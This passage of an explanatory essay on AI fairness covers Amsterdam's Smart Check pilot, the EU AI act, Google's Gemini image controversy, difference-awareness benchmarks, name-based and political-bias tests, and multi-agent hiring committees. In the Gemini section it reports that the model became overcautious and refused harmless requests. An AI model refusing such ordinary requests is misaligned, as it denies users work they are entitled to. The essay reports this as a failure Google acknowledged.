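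Amsterdam was both provider and deployer, and had already done much of what the act asks. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the Smart Check entry in the public algorithm register, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment and training against relying too heavily on the model. One employee was to check each flag, another to investigate and a third to decide on the benefit. These measures did not make the model fair or effective, but testing revealed both failures in time to stop it after one short pilot. The register has been less reliable than the testing. The entry marks Smart Check as out of use, but a version last changed in September 2025 still describes it as having treated groups more equally than staff did.

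The act also leaves open which measure of fairness to use and when a difference between groups is justified. Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who studied the question for the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, argues that fairness metrics can measure a difference but cannot determine whether it is justified. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports that the College, one of the authorities responsible for fundamental rights under the act, now thinks testing for bias may not be enough to judge the risk of discrimination.

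In the childcare affair, the act would have applied to the risk model, which learned from data. It would probably not have covered the "high allowance" rule, because the act excludes systems that only follow rules people wrote. It also would not have applied to the all-or-nothing practice, which was an interpretation of a benefits law.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems of this kind, and public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to make systems already in use by December 2, 2027 comply. In the meantime, Dutch agencies must still follow the data protection and equal treatment laws that regulators used against the tax office. They also have a framework for assessing risk profiling, which the College voor de Rechten van de Mens published in January 2025, according to the Ministerie van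 Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Racisme en Discriminatie* (2025), a letter from the interior minister to parliament.

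## Chatbots and image generators and fairness across many answers

Amsterdam built Smart Check for one task, so the city could measure how often the model wrongly flagged applicants from each group. The models behind chatbots and image generators have no single task or fixed population. The same paragraph about a person might be used in a joke, a job reference or a diagnosis, and treating that person fairly means something different in each.

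A set of answers can also be unfair in a way that no single answer can. If an image generator produces a thousand pictures of a doctor and all of them show white men, the set misrepresents doctors in general. Nobody could object to any one of the pictures, because each shows only one person.

It is less clear what mix of people a set of 1,000 pictures should show. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024), a paper about large language models (LLMs), discusses image searches for "CEO". The results could show women and men equally, or they could match the share of women among CEOs where the user lives. If a tenth of local CEOs are women, the 1,000 pictures would include about 500 women under the first target and 100 under the second. A developer cannot determine which target to choose by testing the model.

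### The Gemini images of February 2024

In early February 2024, Google began letting users of its Gemini chatbot create pictures of people. When some users asked for soldiers and political figures from American and European history, Gemini varied their race and sex, even though nearly all of these people had been white men. Google had paused the feature by February 22 (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Critics, including Elon Musk, were calling the company "woke".

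The next day a Google senior vice president published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Google had tuned the feature to show people of various ethnicities when someone asked for football players or a person walking a dog. This tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

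Google did not publish the details, but a simple rule shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an image generator picks one of four ethnic groups at random for each person it draws. Across 1,000 requests for a doctor, it will show about 250 people from each group. If someone asks for four pictures of a US senator in 1800, when all senators were white men, the chance that all four show a white person is 1 in 256.

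Google's goal made sense for the whole range of pictures that users see, but Google mistakenly pursued it in every request, including those that already determined what the people should look like. Raghavan wrote that someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. Only Google could correct this mistake. Anthis and colleagues note that outsiders could not work out how Gemini turned a request into a picture, partly because one system passed instructions to another.

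Google resumed generating pictures of people in August 2024 with a newer image model, at first for paying users. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar mistakes in text. In its examples, Gemini suggested Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China, and Anthropic's chatbot Claude wrongly said that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women.

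### When identical treatment is the mistake

Wang and colleagues blame these errors on a common assumption that a fair model treats every group identically. They reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model could score perfectly on 32 of them by ignoring group differences. They argue that a model also needs *difference awareness*, the ability to recognize when a difference between groups matters.

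They wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. Some questions are factual, such as whether a synagogue may restrict its search for a director to Reform Jews. Others depend on values, such as whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts.

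Each model gets two scores. Suppose it picks the correct group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the 1,000 that do not. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 60 percent. Its *contextual awareness*, which falls when a model draws distinctions it should not, is 600/(600 + 200), or 75 percent. Two models that did almost perfectly on older fairness tests seldom scored above 75 percent on either measure.

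Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to draw distinctions where they should not have.

The factual questions provide the best evidence, because a model that misstates the law is wrong whether or not one agrees with the law. Scores on the value questions partly measure agreement with the people who wrote the questions. Someone who shares the Justice Department's view of race-conscious hiring would reject the "correct" answer about management analysts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that users may hold other values and suggest that they choose only the question sets they find relevant.

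The scores also depend heavily on wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested one of the same models, Gemma 2 9B, with 22 combinations of prompts. On the recruitment questions, the model's difference awareness ranged from 2 to 83 percent.

Models may be better at noticing differences than these tests suggest. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that models fall back on equal treatment because it is a shortcut. They had ten models decide whether group membership should matter in a given case before answering the question. This gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But giving a model the correct answer to the first step did not always improve its final answer, so recognizing a relevant difference is only part of the task.

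### Replies to users with different names

OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) examines how ChatGPT treats its users, whereas most fairness tests look at how a model treats the people it is asked about. The researchers took the opening messages of real conversations and had the model answer each one several times, changing only the user's stored name. Another model, GPT-4o, then compared the replies so that the researchers did not have to read private chats.

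In one example, a user asked for five simple projects for "ece", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT suggested engineering projects 95 percent of the time when the user was called Anthony, but only about half the time when the user was called Ashley. Either kind of project is a reasonable reply, so neither user could tell that anything was wrong.

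Ashley will sometimes get education projects and Anthony engineering projects by chance, so the researchers subtracted the rate of the reverse pairing. With the figures above, a random pair of replies fits the stereotype about 47.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.95) and reverses it about 2.5 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.05), which gives a score of 45 percent. If both names got engineering projects half the time, each pairing would occur 25 percent of the time and the score would be zero.

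Such large gaps were rare. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), names led to harmful stereotypes in about 0.1 percent of cases overall, and in up to about 1 percent in some areas with older models. Requests to write a story produced the most stereotypes. The researchers found no significant difference in the quality of replies across names. OpenAI considers even rare cases important because they could do harm in aggregate. At a rate of 0.1 percent, 100 million replies would include about 100,000 more replies that fit a stereotype than replies that reverse one.

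The result is more reliable for gender than for race. GPT-4o's judgments about gender stereotypes matched those of human raters about 90 percent of the time, compared with only 42 percent for stereotypes about Hispanic people. The method changes only the name, so it misses other clues to who someone is, such as their writing style and what they ask about. Other researchers can use the method, but they cannot repeat the main study because only OpenAI has the chats.

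### Tests of political even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025, while the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). The two companies tested for different things.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative in tone. A model grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults, including stating political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and amplifying the user's anger. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than its earlier ones. Strongly worded liberal questions drew more biased answers than strongly worded conservative ones. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's actual replies showed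 political bias, partly because few people ask about politics.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A pair might consist of a request to defend Democratic healthcare policy and a request to defend Republican healthcare policy. The pair scores badly if the model writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other.

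Each test can miss a problem that the other would catch. OpenAI does not penalize a one-sided answer if the user asked for one, so a strong essay for one party and a weak essay for the other could both pass. Anthropic's test would catch that difference. But a model that eagerly told every user they were right might look even-handed on Anthropic's test, while OpenAI's grader would penalize it for amplifying each user's views.

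Anthropic scored Gemini 2.5 Pro at 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 at 96, two Claude models at 95 and 94, GPT-5 at 89 and Llama 4 at 66. It tested its own models with their usual background instructions and GPT-5 without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably affect the results, so the gap between Claude and GPT-5 may not reflect the underlying models. The main grader was a Claude model. GPT-5's grades matched its grades on 92 percent of pairs, but Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a polite, neutral reply that had not done what the user asked.

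A model can treat opposing requests alike and still have political leanings. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios and scored them from −100 for the most conservative values to +100 for the most liberal. Seven scored between 19 and 39, including Claude at about 25. Grok averaged about −8, which was too close to zero to count as a clear lean.

Other researchers let people judge whether an answer is neutral. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly saw popular models as left-leaning, and a small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) defines a neutral answer as one that people on both sides of an issue approve of.

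| Test | What it compares | What it judges |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's name test | Replies to the same message under different names | A pattern across many replies |
| OpenAI's political test | Each answer with a list of faults | Single answers, then their average |
| Anthropic's paired test | Answers to two opposing requests | Pairs of answers |
| *PoliticsBench* | Values expressed across 20 scenarios | A pattern across many answers |
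| Balanced approval | Reactions from people on opposing sides | Single answers |

### A range of views in one answer or across many

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a chatbot can reflect disagreement. A model with *Overton pluralism* gives the whole range of reasonable views in one answer. A model with *distributional pluralism* gives each view as often as some population holds it.

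Suppose 70 percent of a country supports a tax and 30 percent opposes it. With Overton pluralism, everyone who asks about the tax reads the case for it and the case against it. With distributional pluralism, 70 of every 100 users read a supportive answer and 30 read an opposing one. The distributional approach is useful for simulating a survey, but it is a poor way to advise people because each user sees only one side. For portraits of doctors, only the distributional approach is possible, since one portrait cannot show the whole range of people who are doctors.

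Overton pluralism requires someone to decide which views are reasonable, and a bad choice can give weak claims the same standing as strong ones. With distributional pluralism, someone has to choose the population, and a model that matches it will repeat harmful opinions as often as people in that population hold them.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two checks on an answer that presents several views. If people consider five views defensible, and the model gives eight views that include four of those five, its *coverage* is 80 percent (four of the five defensible views) and its *validity* is 50 percent (four of the eight views it gave). Both figures depend on whose judgments went into the list of five.

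Covering more views can also make an answer seem less neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a study that found a moderate negative correlation between covering more views and seeming neutral. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* suggests this may be because adding one group's view can make another group like the answer less, and because a longer answer is harder to read.

### Whether a general-purpose model can be fair at all

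Anthis and colleagues argue that no general-purpose language model can meet the standard definitions of fairness across all its uses. One of these definitions requires a model to ignore traits such as sex and national origin. A lender can delete the column for sex from its records, but ordinary writing is full of references to these traits. If a story says a woman found a trip to South America easy because she is from Portugal, removing her nationality also removes a hint that she visited Brazil. Models can also guess a writer's age, sex and location from other details.

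Group measures raise a different problem because they depend on the population. Suppose a model recommends every applicant who has a certain certificate. In one city, half the men and half the women have it, so the model recommends men and women at equal rates. In another, 60 percent of men and 30 percent of women have it, so the same model recommends men at twice the rate of women. A developer serving both cities cannot equalize the rates in both without changing the rule in one.

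Different uses also call for different information. A lender may need to ignore an applicant's sex, while a doctor may need to know whether a patient is pregnant. Removing all information that might be sensitive in some setting would leave the model useful for very little. A product that combines several models may also be unfair even if each model is fair on its own, as Dwork and Ilvento proved for simpler systems.

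Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop the argument mathematically, so the word "impossibility" is less justified here than it was for COMPAS. But they make a good case that nobody can certify a general-purpose model as fair for every use. A developer can still measure particular problems, as OpenAI did with names, and a hospital or employer can test the model on its own patients or applicants.

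This fits the three levels at which Raman and colleagues would test for harm: the model, the system around it and society. The developer of a speech recognition model can measure how often it mistranscribes speakers of African American Vernacular English. A court that uses the model for transcripts can check whether the errors get into official records and affect rulings. Finding out whether such errors widen inequality across the justice system takes data from many courts. The developer cannot make the last two checks, and researchers can make them only if they know who is using the model.

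### Committees of AI agents

Companies have begun to combine several AI agents, each with its own role, to make one decision. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, tested whether this arrangement affects how job candidates are treated. They changed details in real résumés, such as the candidate's name, university or career gaps, but kept skills and experience the same. One committee of three agents screened each candidate, and a second committee made the final decision. All the agents in each run used the same underlying model.

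Hiring rates differed little between candidates with and without a career gap. But in private assessments that the researchers requested, agents running on a GPT model flagged signs of a gap for 94 percent of candidates who had one and 32 percent of those who did not. Some of that difference is expected because the agents could see the gap, but they also asked for more skeptical investigation of candidates with a gap.

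The results also depended on how the agents were arranged. When a single GPT agent evaluated white and Black British candidates, it requested investigations of more than 87 percent of each group, at nearly equal rates. When the same model worked as a committee, it requested investigations of 30.5 percent of white candidates and 35.7 percent of Black candidates. Black candidates were much less likely to be investigated under the committee, but they could now complain of being treated worse than white candidates.

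A general reminder to avoid bias raised the researchers' overall measure of unequal treatment from 8.6 to 10.1. Specific instructions, such as requiring job-related evidence before treating a career gap as a risk, lowered it to 2.4, while the hiring rate fell only from 92.5 to 90.7 percent.

Those hiring rates are a weakness of the experiment. A committee that hires nine candidates in ten has little room to produce unequal results, even if it is biased. Candidates from top universities got slightly higher scores, which made almost no difference here but could decide who gets the job when there is only one opening. Another weakness is that nobody carried out the requested investigations.

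Still, a company that tested the GPT model alone would have found almost no gap in how often it asked to investigate white and Black candidates. An audit that compared only hiring rates, as some rules for AI hiring tools require, could also miss the gap in the committee. The employer that sets up the committee is best placed to find it, if it records what each agent asked for.
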